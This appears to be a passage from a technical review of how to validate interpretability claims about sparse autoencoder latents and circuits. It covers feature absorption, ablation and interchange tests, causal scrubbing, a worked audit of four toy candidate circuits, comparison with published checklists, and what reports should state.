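A latent can fire only where its label applies and still miss many of the cases it should cover. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Chanin and colleagues in which a latent for words starting with "S" did not fire on particular words. This failure is called feature absorption, and it gets worse as dictionaries get larger.

Absorption happens because the sparsity penalty pushes the SAE to use fewer latents. Suppose an SAE has one latent for words starting with "S" and another for "snake". Both should fire on "snake", but the penalty is lower if only one does. If the "snake" latent's direction also includes the direction for "S", it can reconstruct the activation alone, and the general latent does not fire. The network still represents the first letter, but ablating the general latent has no effect on this word. A researcher might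 wrongly conclude that the model does not use the first letter of "snake".

The researcher also needs to test examples that match the label, such as a list of words starting with "S", to measure how often the latent fires when it should. Testing only passages where the latent fires can't reveal where it fails to fire.

Zhang and colleagues analyse a different outcome that they also call absorption, in which one general latent replaces several specific ones. Suppose that k related concepts, such as apple, banana and pear, are active together. Each consists of a shared direction for fruit plus a distinct part with squared length α². If each active latent costs λ, the options cost

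separate latents = kλ

one shared latent = λ + kα²

The shared latent has an extra cost because it leaves out the distinct parts. It is cheaper when

λ > α²k / (k − 1)

With three concepts and α² = 0.5, the threshold is λ = 0.75. At λ = 1, the loss is 3 with separate latents and 2.5 with the shared one, so the SAE does better with a single latent for fruit. A researcher who tested that latent only on passages about apples could easily label it "apple".

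The formula matched an exact calculation to within 15% in all 30 synthetic settings, but close agreement was likely because that calculation compared the same two options. Trained SAEs are a better test. They switched within one step of the predicted sparsity setting in 12 of 16 cases, and in the other four they kept a mixture of general and specific latents.

In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) looked for latents that seem to match a feature but never fire when it is present. He trained a toy network to compress 32 known features into eight dimensions. It represented 22 of them well and dropped the rest. He then trained SAEs on the network and matched each feature to the latent with the most similar decoder direction. He counted a feature as recovered if the absolute cosine similarity was at least 0.90.

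| SAE | Features recovered, of 22 | Recovered, but the latent never fired |
|---|---|---|
| Well trained | 22 | 2 |
| Deliberately degraded | 18 | 3 |

The two silent matches in the well-trained SAE had similarities of 0.9997 and 0.9998. The toy network had stored some pairs of features as opposite directions, and the SAE had learned one latent for each pair. An SAE latent can't be negative, so each of these latents fired for only one feature in its pair. Bal could still raise the second feature's output by forcing the latent to a negative value, which the SAE never produces itself. This problem is easy to detect by keeping the sign of the similarity, which would then be close to −1.

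The paper's abstract puts the share of recovered features that are inert in a degraded SAE much higher, at up to 77%. This comes from an earlier run in which 17 of 22 matched pairs were inert, but only about a tenth of the features in that run reached the 0.90 threshold, so most of the 17 can't have counted as recovered. The table's 3 of 18 is a better estimate, although it comes from a single training run on a toy network.

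Bal also tested a published SAE for GPT-2 Small on 83 concepts, with eight prompts about each concept and eight about other things. Only seven concepts had a latent with a similarity of at least 0.5, and one of those latents never fired on its concept. Seven cases are too few to estimate how often this happens. More strikingly, a single latent was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. A researcher who labelled latents by their closest concept could have given it any of the eight labels, depending on which concepts she tried.

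### Testing a label by changing the latent

A label also predicts which outputs should change when a researcher alters the latent, and which should not. Bal measures this with

specificity = drop in the target output / average change in the other outputs

If ablating a latent lowers the target's score by 2 and changes the others by 0.1 on average, its specificity is 20. A specificity of 1 means the target changed only as much as the others did on average. The seven matched latents in GPT-2 Small had a median specificity of 1.63, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 5.34. The interval includes 1, so it's unclear whether a typical match affected its own concept more than the others.

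An intervention can also succeed without distinguishing between related labels. In Pythia-160M, Zhang and colleagues added directions for general categories to the residual stream. Adding a category's direction raised the score of the category's name, reversing the direction lowered it, and random directions had less effect. But the direction for a specific member of the category raised the score of the category's name by the same median amount. The experiment therefore supports a label like "something to do with fruit" but can't separate "fruit" from "apple". To separate them, a researcher would have to measure an output for which the two labels imply different results, such as the model's preference for "apple" over "pear".

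The profession classifier provides better evidence for a set of labels. Marks and colleagues chose the 55 irrelevant latents by reading them, without any labelled examples that broke the link between gender and profession, and ablating them had the effect expected from their labels. For comparison, they also used the balanced data to find the 55 latents that contributed most to predicting gender. Ablating those gave the same accuracy on profession. Accuracy on the group that each classifier handled worst (for example, male nurses) was 76.0% with the latents chosen by reading and 62.9% with those chosen from the data. This supports the labels as a set, but a few wrong labels among the 55 would hardly have changed the result.

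A precise description of a circuit can predict when it will fail. In a weight-sparse transformer from Gao and colleagues, one circuit determines whether the model closes a Python list with one bracket or two. The circuit averages an open-bracket signal over all the tokens so far, and the result seems to represent how deeply the list is nested. Suppose the model outputs two closing brackets when this average is above 0.15. Two open brackets among ten tokens give 0.2, so the model correctly treats the list as nested. Among 40 tokens, the same two brackets give 0.05, so we would expect the model to close the list with only one bracket, which is wrong.

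Gao and colleagues tried longer lists, and the full model failed as predicted. Ordinary transformers of similar ability failed too. "Nesting depth" therefore works as a label only for short lists, while "share of tokens that are open brackets" also predicts the model's behavior on long ones.

### Checking the tests against known features

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real language model, so it is hard to know whether a test of SAE quality rewards the right thing. Chanin therefore created artificial activations from 16,384 known features and trained 35 SAEs on them. He compared their scores on three common tests with how closely their decoder directions matched the true features:

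- Sparse probing trains a classifier to detect a property from a small number of latents.
- Spurious correlation removal is based on the profession experiment. It trains a biased classifier, ablates the latents most associated with the unwanted property, and measures how much of the bias disappears.
- Targeted probe perturbation ablates the latents most important to the classifier for one category, and checks that classifiers for related categories suffer less.

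| Test | Latents used | Rank correlation with the true match |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 16 | 0.82 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 10 | 0.65 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 500 | −0.64 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 10 | −0.03 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 500 | 0.60 |

The sparse probing figure is for tasks that combine features the SAE had room to learn with features it didn't. Sparse probing did well on these, but on single features nearly every SAE scored above 0.99, although the average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Its scores also correlated less strongly, at 0.46, with whether latents fired at the right times, because the classifier's threshold can differ for each latent. A latent that often fires weakly where its label doesn't apply can still score well.

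Spurious correlation removal has a more basic problem, which is that it can rank a perfect SAE below trained ones. Chanin built a perfect SAE from the true features, and even with ten latents it scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Faithfulness scores have similarly misranked circuits with known mechanisms. Chanin's result is a reason to distrust the automated benchmark, but not the original profession experiment, in which people chose the latents and the researchers checked the outcome on balanced data.

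This check could not include automatic labelling because artificial features have no names. Automatic labelling gives repeatable scores, but the check can't show whether a higher score means that the SAE has found more of the real features.

### Whether a group shares one role

Circuit diagrams often put several latents in one box with a single label. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) automates this grouping. It represents each latent as a cloud of points, which are the model's hidden states at the tokens where the latent is most active, with more weight given to stronger activations. The distance between two latents is the least total movement needed to turn one cloud into the other. A clustering method then groups nearby latents.

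To test the groups, they showed a language model half of a group's latents and had it write a description. They then mixed the other half with latents from other groups and had the model use the description to pick out a latent from the original group.

| Model and task | New method | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, 50 nodes into 5 groups | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| GPT-2 Small, 50 nodes into 5 groups | 0.69 | 0.69 |
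| Gemma-2-2B, 200 nodes into 20 groups | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| GPT-2 Small, 200 nodes into 20 groups | 0.74 | 0.72 |

The improvement is at most about two percentage points, and between a quarter and two-fifths of the picks were still wrong. The method also depends on each latent's strongest activations, so it can lead to the same mistake as in the BERT example.

A more important limitation is that a language model judged whether the groups made sense. That shows whether their members look similar, but not whether the network uses them in the same way. Another experiment in the paper suggests that latents can look similar without being used similarly. Cao and colleagues matched latents in layers 12 and 13 of Gemma-2-2B. A language model judged 58.6% of their pairs similar, compared with 20.4% for the better of two older methods that compare decoder directions. They then replaced latents in one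 layer with their matches from the other. Gemma's loss was 2.7478 with their method and 2.7477 with the older one. Either the closer match in meaning made little difference to the computation, or the replacement changed too little for a difference to show up in the loss.

The members of a group should therefore be similar both in what activates them and in what they do. Marks and colleagues found two latents that both promote the word "to". One is active after words that can take an infinitive, as in "They were excited to", and the other is active on objects, as in "They asked us to". Grouping them under the label "predicts 'to'" would describe their shared effect but hide that they activate on different constructions.

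The group should also be inactive, or at least have no effect, where its label doesn't apply. The circuit for agreement across a relative clause shares more than 85% of its latents with the one for agreement across a prepositional phrase. The label "agreement across a relative clause" would be too narrow for the shared latents, and testing them only on relative clauses would not reveal this.

### Swapping a value between two prompts

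An interchange intervention tests what a group of latents represents. The researcher runs the model on a base prompt while setting those latents to the values they had on a source prompt, then checks whether the model's answer changes as the label predicts.

Marks and colleagues estimate indirect effects based on swaps of this kind. A swap between "The teacher" and "The teachers" can't separate a plural subject from a final "s", but other source prompts can. In the table, the base prompt is always "The teacher", which the intact model continues with "is".

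| Source prompt | Answer if the group represents a plural subject | Answer if it represents a final "s" |
|---|---|---|
| The teachers | are | are |
| The children | are | is |
| The bus | is | are |

A group could pass all three tests by representing the answer "are" instead of the subject's number. To check this, the researcher can use "Yesterday the teacher" as the base, which the model continues with "was". If the group represents number, swapping in its value from "The teachers" should change the answer to "were", which neither prompt would produce by itself. If the group only promotes "are", the swap should make "are" more likely.

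The usual score is interchange accuracy, the share of swaps that give the predicted answer. It can be misleading if many swaps are predicted to leave the answer unchanged. If half are, a group of features with no effect on the answer scores 50%. Researchers should therefore report accuracy separately for the swaps that should change the answer.

The RAVEL benchmark applies a similar idea to facts by testing whether changing latents can alter one attribute, such as the country a model associates with a city, without disturbing others. The Gemma-2-2B SAE that Chanin tested scored 0.68 out of 1 for making the intended change.

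### Testing the whole explanation at once

Causal scrubbing, which researchers at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests a complete explanation instead of a single value. It replaces the activations that should be irrelevant if the explanation is correct, swaps those that should be equivalent, and checks whether the model still performs as well.

Suppose a researcher claims that three latents represent whether the subject is plural, and that nothing else affects the choice between "is" and "are". For the prompt "The teachers", she takes the values of the three latents from another prompt with a plural subject, such as "The old dogs". She takes all the other activations from an unrelated prompt, such as "A letter". If her claim is correct, the model should still choose "are". She repeats this with many random replacements and compares the results with the intact model's.

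Now suppose the three latents respond only to regular plurals, and the model recognises words like "children" through another latent that the explanation leaves out. If a fifth of the plural prompts have irregular nouns, one replacement in five will give the three latents the wrong values, and accuracy on plural prompts will fall from 100% to 80%. But if all the prompts have regular nouns, accuracy will stay at 100% and the error will go unnoticed.

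An explanation with very little content can also pass the test. If every detail of every activation counts as relevant, the researcher has nothing to replace, and the model performs exactly as before. Her result is therefore informative only if she also reports how much of the network the explanation allowed her to replace.

### Does a mechanism need a human name?

These tests may be too strict. Training rewards accurate predictions, whether or not the network makes them with concepts that people have words for, so a researcher who insists on a readable label might reject a real mechanism. But a plausible label is weak evidence of what a feature means, because people and language models can find one for almost any collection of passages.

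Both points are reasonable, but they apply to the name more than to the role. A latent may lack a human label because no short phrase describes what it does. It lacks a stable role if what activates it, or its effect on the output, changes unpredictably between contexts. The average in the bracket circuit has no everyday name, but its role is stable enough that the researchers could use it to predict mistakes on lists they had not yet tried. The label "female names" is easy to understand, but it fitted one node in the replication of that work only after pruning, so it doesn't describe the node's role in the intact network.

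A researcher can test whether a latent has a stable role even if she can't name that role. She can describe the latent by a formula or a set of examples, use half of the prompts to estimate how changing it affects the output, and check whether the estimate holds on the other half. If it does, the latent may belong to a real mechanism that nobody has yet put into words. But she can't claim from this test that the latent represents plural subjects or any other familiar concept. Gao and colleagues found that only some of the nodes they examined kept a single meaning across all the training text, so some labels may have to be limited to a particular task.

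Replacing labels with formulas creates a different risk, because a sufficiently flexible description can fit anything. To compare a network with an algorithm, researchers need an alignment map, a function that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. Sutter and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly general assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the map can be complex enough. They also trained such maps on randomly initialised language models, and the maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on the name-completion task even though the models can't do it.

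This is possible because the map can compute the algorithm itself. If every prompt produces a different activation, a powerful map can recover the whole prompt from the activation and calculate the algorithm's variables. To carry out a swap, it can then produce an activation that makes the network give the predicted answer, so the network passes the test without implementing the algorithm.

Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear maps. That makes the test meaningful, but it assumes that networks represent the relevant variables linearly. If they don't, the test will reject real mechanisms. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

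SAE latents leave less room for this kind of fitting because researchers usually train the SAE before choosing a behaviour to explain. But they still choose which latents to include, how to group them and what to call them. They can limit this freedom by fixing those choices before testing on new prompts, and by checking that the same procedure doesn't work equally well on a random network.

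## A worked audit of four candidate circuits

A researcher with several candidate circuits can save a lot of work by running the cheap checks first. The small network from earlier, which detects a word in the prompt, can show the whole process. It answers "yes" whenever this margin is positive:

margin = max(a, a′) + g − h − 1.5

As before, a and a′ are both 3 when the word is present and 0 otherwise, and g and h are always 5. The researcher doesn't know this formula. She has four candidates for the circuit that detects the word:

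- the pair {a, a′}, which is the real detector
- the single latent {a}
- a group of correlates, which fire whenever the word appears but which the output never reads
- the constant {g}

### The order of the checks

1. Count how many prompts call for each answer. This needs no model runs. If every prompt contains the word, she adds as many without it.
2. Run the intact network once per prompt and compare each latent's activity with and without the word. If the selection score uses only activity, the same records are enough for a shuffled-label null.
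3. Ablate everything except the candidate, then ablate only the candidate. For four candidates and 100 prompts, this takes 800 runs.
4. Repeat the ablations with another replacement value, such as the latent's value on a different prompt.
5. Ablate correlated latents as a group, then restore them one at a time.
6. Test the label on prompts that distinguish it from similar labels. This takes few runs, but someone has to write the prompts.
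7. Repeat the whole search on resampled prompts, on shuffled labels and on a random network.

Balance comes first because later checks depend on it. If all the prompts contain the word, a and a′ are always 3 and g is always 5, so we can't tell a detector from a constant by their activity. On a balanced set, a and a′ are 0 on the half of the prompts without the word, while g stays at 5, so g can't be detecting the word. The correlates also pass this check.

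How long the final step takes depends on the search method. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, timed several methods on the name-completion task in GPT-2 Small. Finding and scoring a circuit took 87 seconds with integrated gradients and 3,322 seconds with ACDC, which tests deletions one by one. Twenty repeats would take about half an hour with integrated gradients and more than 18 hours with ACDC. With a fast search, an auditor can do the reruns before the label tests.

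### Keeping and removing each candidate

The table shows how often the ablated network gives the same answer as the intact one. "Keep" means the researcher zeroes everything except the candidate, and "remove" means she zeroes only the candidate.

| Candidate | Word-only prompts, keep | Word-only prompts, remove | Balanced prompts, keep | Balanced prompts, remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, a′} | 100% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
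| {a} | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Correlates | 0% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| {g} | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

A complete circuit should score high when she keeps it and low when she removes it. On balanced prompts, a low score is 50%, because a network that always gives the same answer agrees with the intact one on half of them.

On word-only prompts, the constant scores exactly the same as the real pair. On balanced prompts, they differ only in the "keep" column, where g falls to 50% because it always produces "yes".

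Scores of 50% and 50% don't prove that a latent is a constant. Suppose the network used the smaller of a and a′ instead of the larger. The network would then answer "no" to every prompt whether we kept only a or removed only a. Latent a would therefore get the same two scores as g, even though it detects the word.

Step 4 separates these two cases. If the researcher replaces the latent with its value on a random prompt from the balanced set, agreement for g returns to 100%, because that value is always 5. In the network that uses the smaller value, a would be wrong on half the prompts, but the error would change the answer only when the word is present, so agreement would be 75%.

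The correlates fail both ablation tests. The network always answers "no" when she keeps only the correlates, and removing them changes nothing. Different prompts or another replacement value wouldn't help, because the output doesn't depend on the correlates.

The single latent {a} is sufficient but seems unnecessary. A researcher who required both would discard it, although it is half of the real detector. To find the backup, she can start with the latents whose activity closely follows a. This search finds a′, but it also finds the correlates. If there are three correlates, the group has five members:

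| Intervention, balanced prompts | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Remove all five | 50% |
| Remove all five, then restore a | 100% |
| Remove all five, then restore a′ | 100% |
| Remove all five, then restore any one correlate | 50% |

The joint removal shows that the network needs something in the group, and the restorations show that either a or a′ is enough. These tests take six runs per prompt. A third copy outside the group would still hide the effect of the joint removal.

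### Comparison with published checklists

Checklists for circuits date back to at least 2023. Shi and colleagues note that the original analysis of the name-completion circuit that year tested faithfulness, completeness and minimality. Three recent examples cover different parts of the audit.

*MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) trains a reinforcement learning agent to find circuits in GPT-2 Small by deleting connections. It checks the circuits in three ways. Ground-truth recovery measures how many of the components named in earlier studies the circuit contains. Necessity measures how much of the behaviour remains without the circuit. Specificity compares the circuit with a random one of the same size.

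CircuitKIT, software by Seth and colleagues, has six standard tests. Two keep the circuit and replace everything else, either with values from an altered prompt (patching) or with zeros or averages (ablation). The others measure stability across resampled prompts, robustness to changes in the prompts, performance compared with random circuits and circuits chosen by weight size, and transfer to a related task.

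Mechanistic Validity is an online framework for judging claims about circuits. Mechanistic Validity's *The Five Validity Types* lists 27 criteria. The part closest to this audit is a five-step protocol in Mechanistic Validity's *The Neuroscience Lens*, which covers necessity, sufficiency, specificity, consistency and confound control. (Confound control here means checking that the ablation method did not cause the effect.)

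The next table applies the keep and remove tests from each checklist to the toy network. The altered prompt is one without the word.

| Candidate | Khadka | Seth and colleagues | Mechanistic Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, a′} | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| {a} | Fails necessity | Passes | Fails necessity |
| Correlates | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| {g} | Fails | 0 under patching, 1.67 under zero ablation | Fails |

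None of CircuitKIT's six tests removes the circuit from an otherwise intact network, and its keep tests give {a} and {a, a′} the same perfect scores. The stability test might provide a clue if repeated searches switched between a and a′. The constant scores 0 on one keep test and 1.67 on the other, which should make a researcher suspicious. But CircuitKIT has an option to limit scores to between 0 and 1, which would turn the 1.67 into a perfect 1.

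Before a search, CircuitKIT can run a useful check on a dataset, testing for class balance, duplicate prompts and whether the model usually gives the right answer. Khadka's tests and the Mechanistic Validity protocol don't include this check as a separate step. They reject g for a different reason, which is that their replacement values come from altered prompts, where g is still 5.

*The Neuroscience Lens* and Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* both reject {a} without looking for its backup. *The Neuroscience Lens* warns that other components can compensate when one is removed, but its protocol has no joint-removal step. *Verdicts* sorts claims into five tiers and requires necessity for every tier above the lowest. The claim about {a} would therefore stay at "Proposed", the tier for claims without causal evidence, even though keeping only {a} preserves every answer.

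Ground-truth recovery is only possible for behaviours that someone has already explained, though it seems like the strongest check. One of Khadka's seven test behaviours, naming a country's capital, had no published circuit. For the other six, his circuits contained most or all of the components named in the published circuits. His circuit for gendered pronouns contained all seven, but it had 628 connections. Those connections have 1,256 endpoints in a graph of 158 nodes, so a circuit that large could include seven particular nodes by chance. A better test would also count how many of the named components appear in random circuits of the same size.

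Low overlap with published components is also hard to interpret. Seth and colleagues used a method called CD-T to find a faithful circuit in GPT-2 Small, which scored 0.89 under patching and 1.00 under ablation. None of its 15 highest-ranked components was among the 15 published attention heads, and they conclude that equally faithful circuits can differ completely from the published one. But 12 of those 15 components were MLPs, which the published list leaves out. The circuit they scored was probably also much larger than 15 components, since the same sparsity setting kept about 70% of the components in their other experiments. So it may have contained many of the published heads.

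"Specificity" has different meanings in these checklists. For Khadka, it means beating a random circuit, while Mechanistic Validity also requires that removing the circuit damages other tasks less than its own. Mechanistic Validity recommends a table of this damage, with a row for each circuit and a column for each task. Large values only on the diagonal would indicate specialised circuits. CircuitKIT's transfer test can't replace this table, because components that many tasks need would also transfer well.

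None of these tests checks whether a circuit's labels are right. Khadka states that his method automates the search but not the interpretation of each component. Elsewhere, Mechanistic Validity's *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens* does distinguish between showing that a component belongs to a circuit and showing what role it has there. Its *Case Study* of SAE latents points out that if a label was written from a latent's strongest activations, those activations can't also serve as evidence for it. It also notes that researchers rarely test whether a latent labelled "deception" stays inactive on sarcasm or fiction.

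All three checklists use a random circuit or set of components as the usual null, rather than the best result of an equally long search. *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens* also recommends trying the analysis on a random network, which should yield no confirmed connections.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) argues for shared audit guidelines but warns that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. The constant's perfect scores on word-only prompts are an example.

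### What a report should state

Readers need to know the settings as well as the scores, because reasonable settings can lead to different conclusions. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tried 15,840 combinations of settings on the name-completion task in GPT-2 Small, taking each option from a published implementation. Of these, 7,561 produced a claim about the circuit, and 73.2% of pairs of these claims disagreed. Much of the disagreement came from circuit size, and the figure fell to 27.1% when size was fixed and left out of the claim. The circuits themselves overlapped little, with a median Jaccard index of 0.04.

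A report on a circuit should therefore include:

- **Selection score:** which score ranked the candidates, how many candidates the search considered, and whether the final test used new prompts.
- **Ablation value:** what replaced each activation, and how the result changed with at least one other value. For name completion in Gemma-2-2B, Seth and colleagues' circuit scored 1.00 under patching but only 0.24 under zero ablation. Li and Subramani mention another option, the constant that minimises the model's loss. For g this would be about 5, so removing g would have no effect.
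- **Prompt balance:** the number of prompts for each answer and each template.
- **Nulls:** what the comparison cases were, how many there were, and whether the researcher repeated the whole search on each.
- **Overlap across reruns:** the size of each circuit, the average overlap (with near-duplicates counted separately and as one), and whether the reruns used new prompts or new templates.
- **Label tests:** what each label predicts, which similar labels the prompts could rule out, and where the prediction failed. Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, goes further and proposes registering the prediction before generating the test data.

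Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, would also have the audit state the assumptions behind any causal claim, test at least one of them, and explain what changes if they are false. For {a}, one assumption is that no other latent can do what a does. If another latent can, the failed remove test no longer counts against a.

The evidence that researchers omit this information is limited. None of the ten papers in the first audit had a section on such assumptions, but they were not a random sample. A second audit of 30 papers had the same result, but its coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not have found a section in the main text. The recommendation is still useful regardless of how many papers already follow it.

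The wording should match the evidence. *The Neuroscience Lens* suggests a phrase for each level, and the toy candidates fit three of them.

| Evidence | Suggested wording | Toy example |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity alone | "Causally implicated" | {g}, balanced prompts, zero ablation |
| Sufficiency alone | "A sufficient route, not shown necessary" | {a} |
| Both, without specificity | "Real mechanism, not shown task-specific" | {a, a′} |
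| Necessity and specificity, without consistency | "Task-specific on the tested distribution" | None |
| All five criteria | "Implements [function] robustly" | None |

g would qualify as a "real mechanism" if it were tested on word-only prompts with zero ablation, so the phrase means little unless the report also gives the prompts and the replacement value. The strongest wording also requires a test of the circuit's label, which the five criteria don't include. If the prompts contained only regular nouns, a detector of words ending in "s" could meet all five criteria under the label "plural".

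*The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens* also recommends writing "a circuit" instead of "the circuit" when only one search method has found it. For the toy network, the researcher could write: "On 100 balanced prompts, the pair {a, a′} is sufficient and jointly necessary for the network's answer, under both zero ablation and resampling. Either latent alone is sufficient. We did not test other tasks."
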